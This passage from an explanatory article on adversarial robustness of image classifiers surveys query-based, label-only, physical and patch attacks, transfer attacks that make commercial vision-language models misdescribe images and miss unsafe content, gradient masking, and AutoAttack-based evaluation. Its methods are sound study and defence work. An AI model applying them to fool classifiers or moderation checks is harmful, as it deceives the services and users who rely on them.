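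If the target returns its scores, an attacker can estimate the gradient by slightly raising and lowering each colour value in turn and comparing the results. This takes two queries per value, or 301,056 for a single gradient of a standard ImageNet photograph. Practical methods use fewer queries by estimating slopes along random directions or by changing blocks of pixels together. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) reports that one of these methods, Bandits, needed an average of 727 queries to fool ResNet-50, a common ImageNet network.

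Their own method doesn't estimate gradients at all. It is a random search:

1. Cover the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, each of which raises or lowers each colour by the full budget ε, at random.
2. Pick a square at a random position and, for each of the three colours, set the whole square to either +ε or −ε.
3. Query the target. Keep the square if the correct class's lead over its best rival has shrunk, and otherwise undo it.
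4. Repeat, gradually using smaller squares, until the label changes.

The first squares each cover 5% of the image, or about 50 by 50 pixels in a 224-by-224 photograph. Squares suit convolutional networks, which scan an image with small square filters, because a uniform square fills as many of these filters as possible. When Andriushchenko and colleagues scattered the same number of altered pixels at random, the average number of queries rose from 73 to 339.

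The figure of 73 is for ResNet-50, where the median was only 11 queries. On another network, VGG, the median was one query, so the stripes alone fooled it on at least half the images. The networks had no defence, though, and the perturbation limit of 0.05 let each colour value change by almost 13 of its 255 steps, more than three times RobustBench's limit for ImageNet.

Random search can also beat white-box attacks on defended networks. The best white-box attack on a robust digit classifier had reduced its accuracy to 93.33%. Square Attack, which uses random search, reduced it to 92.58% with fifty runs of up to 20,000 queries each. Square Attack is now one of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

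### Attacks that use only the label

An attacker who sees only the model's label and starts from the original photograph learns nothing until the label changes. The Boundary Attack of Brendel and colleagues therefore starts from an image that the model already labels wrongly, such as random noise, and moves towards the original. In each round, the attacker takes a random sideways step that keeps the distance to the original constant, then a small step towards it. If the label is still wrong, the attacker keeps the new image. The algorithm adjusts the size of the sideways steps so that about half of them leave the label wrong, as expected near a flat boundary.

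On ResNet-50, the attack ended with perturbations about as small as those of white-box attacks, but it took 1.2 million queries per image to converge, compared with 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward passes for the Carlini-Wagner attack. Far fewer queries were enough to make the perturbation hard to see. Brendel and colleagues also fooled two of Clarifai's commercial services, which recognised brands and celebrities. These services were harder to fool than the ImageNet networks, and some of the altered pictures had slightly visible noise. The Clarifai test covered only a handful of images, so it gives no useful success rate.

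The Boundary Attack discards every failed step, although a failure also carries information about where the boundary lies. HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced, uses both outcomes. It first finds a point $x_t$ very close to the boundary by repeatedly halving the interval between a misclassified image and the original. It then queries $B$ tiny random steps $\delta u_b$ from that point and calculates

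$$\hat g = \frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B} \phi(x_t + \delta u_b)\, u_b,$$

where $\phi$ is +1 if the label is wrong and −1 if it is right. Adding the directions that lead to a wrong label and subtracting the rest gives an estimate of the gradient's direction. It has to be done at the boundary, because further away nearly all the answers would be the same. The attack moves along the estimate, returns to the boundary at a point closer to the original, and repeats. The first estimate uses 100 queries and later ones use more.

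On CIFAR-10, HopSkipJump brought about 70% of its adversarial examples within 8/255 of the original images after 1,000 queries. The Boundary Attack needed 20,000 to do the same. Making the model give a particular wrong label is much harder. On ImageNet, the median ℓ∞ perturbation after 20,000 queries was 0.007 when any wrong label counted, but 0.091 (about 23/255) when the attacker chose the label. *GuidedRay* (2026), a recent paper on targeted attacks, assumes an attacker who sees only the top label, has a fixed query limit and holds at least one photograph of the target class.

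| Attack | What the target returns | Queries per image | Result on an ImageNet ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transfer | Nothing | 0 | Depends on the substitute |
| Bandits | Scores | 727 on average | Any wrong label within 0.05 (ℓ∞); 1.4% of attempts fail |
| Square Attack | Scores | 73 on average | Any wrong label within 0.05 (ℓ∞); 0.0% fail |
| HopSkipJump | Label | 1,000 | Median ℓ∞ size 0.057 |
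| HopSkipJump | Label | 20,000 | Median ℓ∞ size 0.007 |
| Boundary Attack | Label | 1.2 million | Converges to a very small ℓ2 size |

The averages for Bandits and Square Attack include only successful attempts. Query counts matter because services charge for queries and limit their rate. Chen and colleagues report that Google's image service allowed 1,800 requests per minute at the time. At that rate, 1,000 queries take 33 seconds and 1.2 million take about 11 hours. A service can also watch for accounts that send long runs of nearly identical images, a check that a pure transfer attack avoids.

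### Changes that are not small

An ℓp norm is only one way to measure how much an attack changes an image. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues list others, including how visible the change is and the distance between the original and altered images along the surface formed by realistic images.

Rotating and shifting a photograph takes only three numbers: an angle, a horizontal shift and a vertical shift. An attacker can try every combination of 31 angles, seven horizontal shifts and seven vertical shifts, a total of 1,519 candidates, and needs only the model's predicted labels to check them. Colour attacks are similarly simple because one rule changes the brightness or hue of every pixel. Dimming a picture by 20% lowers a pixel value of 200 by 40, five times the usual limit for CIFAR-10 attacks, but people still see the same object in weaker light. *A Semantic Decoupling-Based Two-Stage Rainy-Day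 Attack for Revealing Weather Robustness Deficiencies* (2026) combines simulated raindrops with changes in lighting. This attack reduced accuracy more than an earlier one did on three of four CLIP-type classifiers.

A patch attack leaves most of the picture alone and replaces one region completely:

$$x' = (1-m)\odot x + m \odot p$$

The mask $m$ is 1 inside the patch and 0 elsewhere, $p$ is the patch, and $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The attacker can optimise $p$ over many photographs and positions, then print it as a sticker. The patch is in plain view, so the attack relies on people ignoring it. For models that learned from captions, the patch may be just a written word. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) tests such models on photographs with misleading text added and on unmodified photographs that fool classifiers.

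An attacker can also edit an image through a generative model $G$, which turns a short list of numbers $z$ into a picture. The attacker changes $z$, rather than individual pixels, to maximise the classifier's loss on $G(z)$. A small change in $z$ may alter the pose, the background or the length of an animal's fur, and the result still looks like a photograph. However, limiting the change in $z$ doesn't guarantee that the image still depicts the same class, whereas limiting each pixel's change to a few intensity levels more or less does. A success rate for this kind of attack therefore means little unless people have checked the images.

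### Expectation over transformation

A perturbation computed for one digital image often stops working once someone prints it and photographs it from another angle. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, addressed this by optimising the average result over many viewing conditions, a method they called expectation over transformation:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[\log P\big(c \mid t(x')\big) - \lambda\, d\big(t(x'),\,t(x)\big)\Big]$$

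Here $t$ is one set of conditions drawn at random from a range $T$, $c$ is the class the attacker wants, and $d$ measures how different the altered object looks from the original under those conditions. The constant $\lambda$ sets the penalty for a visible change. At each step the attacker samples some conditions, calculates the gradient for each, and uses the average gradient to update the object.

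Suppose there are only two views. Pattern P gives the target class a probability of 99% from the front and 0.1% from the side, and pattern Q gives it 60% from both. The average log-probability is about −3.46 for P and −0.51 for Q, so the method ranks Q higher, and Q works from both views.

In their physical experiment, Athalye and colleagues tried to make a classifier label a model turtle as a "rifle", a target class chosen at random. They had full access to the classifier, an Inception-v3 network with 78% accuracy on ImageNet. They changed the turtle's surface colours but not its shape. They simulated variation in the camera's distance and angle, the lighting, the background, camera noise and the 3D printer's colour errors. For any fixed view, each pixel of the rendered picture is a weighted sum of surface colours plus a constant, so the gradient with respect to those colours is easy to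 compute.

They then printed the turtle and photographed it 100 times from different viewpoints. The network labelled 82% of the photographs "rifle", 16% as another wrong class, and 2% correctly. For a baseball with "espresso" as its target, it labelled 59% "espresso", 31% as another wrong class, and 10% correctly. The network had labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time, so printing alone doesn't explain the errors.

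The experiment shows that an object can fool a classifier from most angles, but it is weak evidence of how often an attacker would succeed in general. It used only two objects and one undefended network, and the 100 photographs of each object all test the same attack. A larger simulated test, with 200 pairs of objects and targets, had an average success rate of 83.4%, with much lower rates for some pairs. Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack work under a wider range of conditions generally required a more visible change.

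### Current vision-language models

Large vision-language models take an image and a question and reply in text, so a user can turn one into a classifier by asking what a picture shows. Researchers had transferred attacks to GPT-4 and Claude 3 by 2024. Nie and colleagues later tested ten commercial models with a budget of 16/255. They altered 1,000 photographs so that, to three CLIP networks, each would resemble a different, randomly chosen target photograph. They counted an attack as a success if the commercial model's descriptions of the altered photograph and the target scored above 0.5 for similarity. The average success rate was 77.1%, with 77.2% on GPT-5.4, 81.6% on Claude 4.6 and 80.9% on Gemini 3.1. They also tried a budget of 8/255 on six of the models, where the success rate was 47.7%.

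An older transfer method, AnyAttack, succeeded only 2.1% of the time on the same ten models. A low success rate may therefore reflect a weak attack rather than a robust model. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (February 2026) still described direct transfer as less effective on closed commercial models because they differ more from the substitutes.

Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy (2026), in *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?*, covered parts of each photograph and recorded how an open model's description changed, then concentrated the perturbation on the parts that changed it most. Without querying the attacked models beforehand, they succeeded on 93% of 100 image pairs with GPT-5, 81% with Gemini 3.5 Flash and 64% with Claude Sonnet 4.6. They counted a similarity of only 0.3 as success. When the description had to match all three keywords chosen for the target image, the rates were 19%, 16% and 10%.

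Results vary widely with the set-up. The M-Attack method scored 96% on GPT-5 in Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy's test but 29.1% on GPT-5.4 in Nie and colleagues' test. The tests used different thresholds, substitutes and model versions, so the gap doesn't show that GPT-5.4 is more robust.

Descriptions are also an indirect test of classification. The task closest to labelling in these experiments is content moderation, where the model decides whether an image is unsafe. GPT-5.5 flagged 76.3% of the original unsafe images, but only 9.1% after Nie and colleagues perturbed them. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged 65.7% of the originals and 1.0% of the perturbed versions. Longer reasoning didn't reliably help. In the description task, 64% of the attacks on GPT-5.5 succeeded without reasoning and 70% with high reasoning effort.

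A more robust image encoder, the part that processes the picture, seems to help somewhat. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) scored models on whether they named the main object under a 16/255 transfer attack, and two robust encoders gave accuracy 10–12% higher than their closest competitors. *Dual Adversarial Fine-tuning for Enhancing Robustness of Large Vision Language Model* (2026) found that ordinary CLIP, used as a classifier, had no robustness even at 2/255.

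### Defences built for one norm and budget

If a network gives the right label everywhere within a perturbation budget, no black-box attack can succeed within that budget. Transfer and query attacks matter because they work on networks whose owners rely on secrecy, and because they can expose a defence that has only disabled gradient-based attacks. Even a perfect defence within the ℓ∞ ball around a photograph does not guarantee the right label for changes outside it, such as rotating the photograph by ten degrees.

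Robustness may not even carry over from one norm to another. Mądry and colleagues trained a digit classifier against ℓ∞ changes of up to 0.3, and it kept 88.25% accuracy under Square Attack at that budget. When Andriushchenko and colleagues switched to ℓ2 changes of up to 2.5, its accuracy fell to 2.4%. Neither budget contains the other. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.3 gives an ℓ2 size of 8.4, far over the ℓ2 limit. But turning six black pixels white stays within the ℓ2 limit, even though each pixel changes by more than three times the ℓ∞ limit. Training with a much larger budget is not a simple fix, because some changes within it would alter the true class.

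Talluri reports a gap of 23.5 percentage points between average and worst-case robustness when leading CIFAR-10 defences face attacks under several norms. He also cites MultiRobustBench, a benchmark that tested 16 models against nine attacks at 20 strengths each. When the attacker could choose the most damaging attack, the models did worse than random guessing.

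## How is robustness measured, and why have defences been overrated?

Measured robust accuracy is only an upper bound, because an attack that fails on an image may have missed an adversarial example that exists. Weak testing can therefore only make a defence look better than it is. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* that one working attack is enough to break a defence, while its designers have to show that no attack can succeed. Certified methods prove lower bounds instead, though Croce and colleagues note that these are often well below a network's real robustness.

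### Why testers combine attacks image by image

Running several attacks tightens the upper bound on robust accuracy, as long as the tester counts an image as a failure when any of the attacks fools the network on it. Suppose a network labels ten test images correctly. One attack fools it on images 1, 2 and 3, and another fools it on images 3 and 4. Alone, the attacks give robust accuracies of 70% and 80%. Together, they fool the network on images 1 to 4, so the robust accuracy is at most 60%.

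In symbols, let $c(a,x)$ be 1 if the network still labels image $x$ correctly under attack $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then, over $N$ images,

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_x \min_a c(a,x) \;\le\; \min_a \frac{1}{N}\sum_x c(a,x).$$

The left side takes the most damaging attack for each image, as Athalye and his co-authors recommend. The right side takes the single attack with the best overall score, which can miss many images that other attacks would fool. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) tested one CIFAR-10 network with four attacks and found robust accuracies of 59.1%, 33.6%, 31.2% and 64.2%. Counting an image as correct only if the network withstood all four attacks lowered the figure to 29.4%, compared with the 58.6% that the network's designers had reported.

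### AutoAttack

Those four attacks make up AutoAttack. Croce and Hein built it because even researchers who tried to follow published guidelines often tested their defences badly, and they blamed the need to tune attacks afresh for each defence. They fixed all the settings in advance and chose attacks that tend to fail on different networks:

1. Auto-PGD with the cross-entropy loss takes 100 steps, which start at twice the size of the budget and shrink when progress stalls. This covers cases where PGD's fixed step size is wrong.
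2. Auto-PGD with a margin-based loss aims in turn at the nine wrong classes with the highest scores. This covers networks on which the gradient of cross-entropy vanishes.
3. FAB, a minimum-norm attack, looks for the nearest decision boundary instead of the highest loss. It still works on some networks whose gradients mislead PGD.
4. Square Attack, the random search, makes up to 5,000 queries and uses no gradients at all.

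Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to change, so the final count is automatically the combined one.

The margin-based loss is the difference of logits ratio (DLR). For a correctly labelled image, its basic untargeted form is

$$\text{DLR} = -\frac{z_{(1)} - z_{(2)}}{z_{(1)} - z_{(3)}},$$

where $z_{(1)}$, $z_{(2)}$ and $z_{(3)}$ are the three highest scores in order. Scores of 10, 8 and 3 give −2/7, or about −0.29. Multiplying every score by 100 makes the gradient of cross-entropy round to zero but leaves the DLR at −0.29, so the attack carries on as before.

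The table shows robust accuracies that Croce and Hein measured on five defended CIFAR-10 networks, each identified by the name of the defence's lead author. The budget was 8/255 or 0.031, which are almost the same.

| Defence | Clean | Auto-PGD (cross-entropy) | Auto-PGD (DLR) | FAB | Square Attack | All four | Originally reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry | 87.1% | 44.8% | 44.3% | 44.8% | 53.1% | 44.0% | 47.0% |
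| Atzmon | 81.3% | 79.7% | 41.2% | 40.7% | 48.0% | 40.2% | 43.2% |
| Xiao | 79.3% | 40.0% | 32.3% | 79.3% | 20.4% | 18.5% | 52.4% |
| Chan | 93.8% | 2.1% | 0.5% | 58.1% | 71.4% | 0.3% | 15.5% |
| Pang | 93.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 35.8% | 0.0% | 31.4% |

The three gradient-based attacks gave nearly the same results on Mądry's adversarially trained network, but on each of the other networks at least one of them did very badly. A tester who used only the cross-entropy attack would have measured 89.5% robust accuracy for Pang's network, when the true figure was zero. The DLR attack was the most dependable, coming within 12 points of the best attack on every network.

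AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the designers had reported for 48 of 49 networks. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks and 30 points for eight. For the other network, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the published figure, which the network's designers had obtained with a test that restarted PGD 180 times and needed much more computation. Croce and Hein describe AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences and don't claim it is the strongest possible attack.

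### The rules of RobustBench

RobustBench ranks defences using AutoAttack, and Croce and colleagues restrict which ones may enter. A network must have gradients that are generally nonzero. It must always give the same output for the same image, which excludes the brain-inspired VOneNet when it runs with simulated neural noise. It must also classify without running an optimisation loop. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the network much more robust, and no standard test measures them reliably.

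Designers also have to publish a paper and share the network's weights, and the organisers then run AutoAttack themselves. If anyone finds a stronger attack, the ranking shows the lower figure in a separate "best known" column. AutoAttack prints a warning when Square Attack brings robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the gradient-based attacks' result, because an attack that doesn't use gradients shouldn't beat attacks that do. Xiao's defence prompted this rule. Its robust accuracy fell from 18.5% to 7.4% when Square Attack was run 30 times instead of once.

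RobustBench is still the usual reference. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) took 186 robust networks from RobustBench's four main tracks: 98 for CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, 20 for CIFAR-10 under an ℓ2 budget of 0.5, 38 for CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 30 for ImageNet.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

Most of the large overestimates of robustness come from gradient masking, which makes a defence's gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples. Athalye and colleagues describe three causes and a remedy for each.

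A defence may contain a step with no useful derivative, such as rounding. Suppose it rounds a pixel value to the nearest tenth and then computes the score $2u - 0.7$ from the rounded value $u$. A pixel at 0.42 rounds to 0.4 and scores 0.1. Changing the pixel slightly doesn't change the rounded value, so the gradient is zero and PGD doesn't move the pixel. But lowering the pixel to 0.34 would change the rounded value to 0.3 and the score to −0.1.

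The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker runs the real defence on the forward pass, but on the backward pass replaces the awkward step with a smooth function that behaves similarly. If the step $g$ changes images only a little, the attacker can simply pretend that it does nothing:

$$\nabla_x f(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\big|_{u=g(x)}$$

In the example this gives a gradient of 2, so the attacker correctly lowers the pixel. The approximation makes individual steps less accurate, so the attack often needs more of them. If the attacker also uses the smooth replacement on the forward pass, the attack works much worse, or not at all, because it targets a different network.

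Athalye and colleagues used BPDA against thermometer encoding, a defence that turns each colour value into a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Its designers had combined it with adversarial training and measured 80% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, which BPDA reduced to 30%. Adversarial training alone gave about 50%, so adding the encoding had made the network easier to fool. This was probably because the designers had trained the network against an attack too weak to find the worst perturbations.

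Randomness can also make a defence look stronger than it is. One ImageNet defence randomly resized and padded each photograph before classifying it. Its designers' strongest attack left 32.8% accuracy, and they dismissed an attack over many more random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues averaged the gradient over random choices, using expectation over transformation, the method that also produced the "rifle" turtle. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though they counted it as successful only if the network misclassified the image in all ten out of ten trials.

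Very long computations can also make gradients vanish or explode. PixelDefend uses a generative model to move each image towards a more probable one before classification, and its designers thought it impractical to differentiate through the whole process. The attackers used BPDA to avoid that calculation and reduced robust accuracy from a claimed 46% to 9%.

An attacker can also attack defences that clean up each image before classifying it by searching only among images that the clean-up step would leave unchanged, a method called reparameterisation. Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest one that its generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the generator's own images, which a perfect version of the defence would have left unchanged. The actual defence found the closest image only approximately, so many of these examples no longer fooled the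 classifier. A BPDA attack on the actual defence succeeded 45% of the time on handwritten digits.

The study examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference. Seven relied on masked gradients, and the new attacks broke six completely and one, Defense-GAN, partly. The other two held up to their designers' claims. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training kept 47% accuracy under attack, and a variant of it kept 15% against perturbations limited to about half the size.

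### Warning signs

Masked gradients often leave traces in a defence's own test results. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack such as FGSM does better than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack does better than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where gradient-based attacks find none.
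- A larger budget doesn't make the attack more successful.

An attacker with more information or more freedom should never do worse, so if one does, the stronger attack isn't working properly. This happened in the designers' own tests of thermometer encoding, where a white-box attack left accuracy at 80%, while a black-box attack using images computed on another network reduced it to 67%.

The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence than their presence. Athalye and colleagues warned that the list might not cover every case, but other researchers began to treat it as a sufficient test. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, argue that some defences that add random noise can pass all five checks even though their apparent robustness comes from gradient masking.

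### Adaptive attacks and the thirteen defences

An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence, with full knowledge of how it works. By 2020, the designers of nearly all new defences were testing them with adaptive attacks. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) attacked thirteen defences from leading conferences using existing techniques, and reduced the accuracy of every one to well below what its designers had claimed. In their own tests, the designers had mostly reused attacks that worked on earlier defences, or had written complicated ones that were hard to optimise.

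Xiao's defence, k-Winners-Take-All, was among the thirteen. It keeps only the largest activations in each layer, here the top 10%, and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image can alter which activations are kept, so the loss changes abruptly and the gradient is informative only very close to the current image. Tramèr and colleagues averaged over 20,000 random points around the image to estimate the overall slope of the loss. For one adversarially trained version, this reduced robust accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%.

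Another defence tried to detect adversarial examples by adding noise to each image and checking how much the classifier's scores changed. Standard attacks produce images that are unusually close to a decision boundary or classified with unusually high confidence, and the detector caught 71.4% of them. Tramèr and colleagues adjusted each image until its scores matched those of an ordinary photograph from another class. The single-noise version of the detector caught 17% of these images, and none when the attackers also averaged over the noise.

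Attacks can also fail because they optimise the wrong objective. One defence trained a separate detector for each class and chose the class with the highest detector score. Its designers tested it with an attack that tried to raise the highest score among the wrong classes. But raising all the scores equally achieves that without changing the label. Tramèr and colleagues instead targeted each wrong class in turn, raising its score relative to the others until it was the highest. This cut robust accuracy from 55% to 37%. They stopped there partly because doubling the number of steps and adding restarts lowered accuracy by only one more point, which suggests that the attack had already found most of the adversarial examples it could.

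They also took readable gradients as a sign that this defence was partly sound, since other robust networks had them. ME-Net deletes random pixels and reconstructs the image before classifying it. They found that without the reconstruction step, its underlying network also had readable gradients and kept about 10% accuracy under attack, although it had never trained on adversarial examples. When the full defence was combined with adversarial training, its accuracy fell from about 50% to 32%, below the 40% or more that adversarial training achieves alone.

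Researchers have continued to overestimate robustness. Talluri's 2026 review covers later findings that TRADES, a popular form of adversarial training, masks gradients under some training settings. It also covers evidence that purification with diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise, collapses once the attacker calculates the gradients correctly and draws enough random samples. AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness, since an attack designed for imbalanced gradients beat it on 16 of 20 defended networks.

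### Can AI agents test defences?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated". Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested this with language-model agents in *AutoAdvExBench*. They collected 51 working implementations of defences from 46 research papers, and added 24 similar defences from a self-study course, written as exercises in code that is easy to analyse. The agent received a defence's code and 1,000 images to attack. It first had to get the defence to run, then make it differentiable, then try FGSM to check that the gradients were useful, and finally build an iterative attack.

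A defence counted as broken if its accuracy under attack fell below half of its clean accuracy. This standard is loose because a fall from 90% to 44% would qualify, whereas an undefended network would fall to about zero. Some of the defences may be partly robust, though, so even a perfect attacker might not break all 51. The table adds results from the later conference version of *AutoAdvExBench*, which included Claude Opus 4.

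| Agent | Exercise-style defences broken | Real defences broken |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% | 13% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 54% | 21% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Best combination of agents | 87% | 37% |

Much of the difficulty with real defences was ordinary programming. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 defences running in the required form, made 22 differentiable, carried out FGSM on 13 and broke 11. No agent broke any of the 16 defences that used an old version of the TensorFlow library, because the agents kept calling functions missing from that version. When masked gradients made an attack fail, Claude 3.7 Sonnet never found the right fix. In one case it replaced a non-differentiable step with an invented gradient that added up the pixels. The tests were cheap, at between $0.51 and $3.74 per defence.

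These results date from 2025, and agents have become much better at programming since, so they could probably now manage well over 37%. *Claudini* (2026) describes agents that devised white-box attacks on language models that were stronger than more than 30 existing methods. It is therefore becoming reasonable to expect new defences to be tested with an automated adaptive attack, although an agent's failure to break a defence proves no more than a person's would.

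### A checklist for judging a defence

1. Is the claim specific enough to test? It should give the dataset, the norm, the budget, the attacker's knowledge and the resulting accuracy. A limit on the attacker's computing time doesn't count as robustness: if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one, the network is no harder to fool.
2. Can other people run it? They need the code, the trained weights and all the settings.
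3. Did the testers attack the whole defence, including any clean-up step, detector or source of randomness? One randomised defence in the 2020 study misclassified 5–10% of unaltered digits on any given try, so an attacker could simply resubmit the same image until it failed.
4. Did they design an attack for this defence after settling its final form? If the designers change the defence in response, they need a new attack.
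5. Does a higher value of the attack's loss always bring it closer to a wrong label?
6. Is the attack's code correct? In one of the thirteen defences, the designers' version of PGD left out the sign operation. It succeeded 8.5% of the time with cross-entropy and over 32% with a margin loss, a suspiciously large gap.
7. Did the attack have enough steps and restarts that adding more barely changes the result?
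8. Did the testers also run AutoAttack and a long attack without gradients, and combine all the results image by image?
9. Does accuracy fall to zero as the budget grows, and are the other warning signs absent?
10. Is the network more robust than one with adversarial training alone, and which part of the defence makes the difference? If designers add a human-aligned feature and adversarial training together, the training may account for all of the robustness. They need to test the network with each part removed.

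## How good are the strongest defences, and how do people compare?

The leading networks in the RobustBench ranking all rely on adversarial training. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, attribute this to the ranking's ban on randomness and optimisation loops at test time. A defence based on human-aligned features has to beat or improve these networks to count as progress.

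### Training against the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that give a low average loss on the training images. Adversarial training looks for weights that keep the loss low after an attacker has made the most damaging permitted change to each image:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L\big(f_\theta(x+\delta),\,y\big)\Big]$$

PGD approximates the maximum, which is the attacker's problem from earlier, while the weights stay fixed. Training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the perturbed images. The old perturbations no longer suit the new weights, so the next batch needs a new attack. The usual CIFAR-10 recipe uses ten PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that this makes each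 training iteration take nine times as much compute as an ordinary one.

Most recent record-holders on CIFAR-10 use a variant called TRADES, from *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2019). It separates being right from being consistent:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[L\big(f_\theta(x),\,y\big) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} \mathrm{KL}\big(p_\theta(x)\,\|\,p_\theta(x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

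KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much the class probabilities $p_\theta$ change when the attacker perturbs the image. A network that gave every image the same probabilities would have no penalty for inconsistency but a high loss on clean images. The constant β sets how much consistency matters relative to clean accuracy.

Raising β doesn't always improve robustness as expected, even when it lowers clean accuracy. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) raised β from 2 to 6 on a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a grid of patches. Clean accuracy fell from 95.2% to 93.1%, while robust accuracy stayed between 70.7% and 71.3% and peaked at β = 3.

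### Why more images help

Adversarial training suffers from robust overfitting, in which the loss on attacked training images keeps falling while robustness on test images gets worse. More training images reduce the problem, and the extra images can be synthetic. A diffusion model trained on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images can generate millions of new ones.

Wu and colleagues varied the share of generated images while holding the rest of the training fixed. With only the original photographs, their network had 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. With equal shares of photographs and generated images, these rose to 93.3% and 71.3%. Robust accuracy was highest, at 73.8%, with 90% generated images, and removing the photographs entirely lowered it by only 0.2 points. PGD is a weaker test than AutoAttack, so the robust accuracies are probably a little high, but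 that can't explain a 17-point improvement.

RobustBench records how far these methods have come on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Year | Main change | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Adversarial training with PGD | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| 2019 | TRADES | 84.92% | 53.08% |
| 2019 | Unlabelled images added | 89.69% | 59.53% |
| 2021 | 100 million generated images | 88.74% | 66.10% |
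| 2023 | 50 million images from a better generator | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 2024 | 300 million generated images | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The networks also became larger over this period, so data can't take credit for every step.

Diffusion models may improve defences through their internal features as well as the extra training images they generate. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers to match their internal activations on attacked images to those of a frozen diffusion model. Adding this to adversarial training with generated images improved clean and robust accuracy on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. A simple classifier built on the diffusion model's features resisted small perturbations better than an ordinary network did, but it still needed adversarial training to be competitive.

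### The best results so far

The 73.71% network, from Bartoldson and colleagues, still leads RobustBench's CIFAR-10 ranking. Adding an operation called MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's features, raises its accuracy under AutoAttack to 75.28%. An attack that used BPDA to get round this operation reduced accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below that of the original network.

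The top ImageNet entry that Bunzel found in July 2026 also uses MeanSparse, on a transformer called Swin-L. Its 62.12% accuracy is against AutoAttack alone. MeanSparse networks lost more than two points to the BPDA attack on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the ImageNet figure is probably somewhat too high.

Two networks outside the ranking have done better. A large vision transformer that Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 passes over the data reached 74.97% on CIFAR-10. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports 71.0% on ImageNet for a billion-parameter network trained with more than a billion captioned images from the web.

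| Dataset and budget | Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 95.76% | 74.97% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | RobustBench leader, 2023 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, 2025 | 82.45% | 44.07% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | MeanSparse Swin-L, 2024 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
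| ImageNet, 4/255 | Wang and colleagues, 2024 | 83.9% | 71.0% |

Differences of a point or two between ImageNet scores mean little unless the models were tested on the same images. Swin-L without MeanSparse scored 59.6% on RobustBench's 5,000 images, but 62.3% on the 1,000 images for which *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* gives results.

Wang and colleagues made training at this scale practical by doing most of it on small images with a weaker attack, which took two steps for their largest network. They finished with a short period of full-size images and three-step attacks. They estimate that using full-size images and strong attacks throughout would have taken about 20 times as much computation. In their tests, a larger network helped little without more data. Moving from a large to a huge transformer added 0.2 points of robust accuracy when both were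 trained only on ImageNet, and 2.2 points when both also used a dataset about ten times as big.

Their largest network was trained only against ℓ∞ attacks, but it kept 70.4% accuracy against ℓ2 changes of up to 2 and 46.7% against ℓ1 changes of up to 75. The best earlier figures for such networks were 56.2% and 33.8%. Robustness under one norm can therefore carry over to others, although Mądry's digit classifier had almost none under a second norm.

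### What robustness costs on ordinary images

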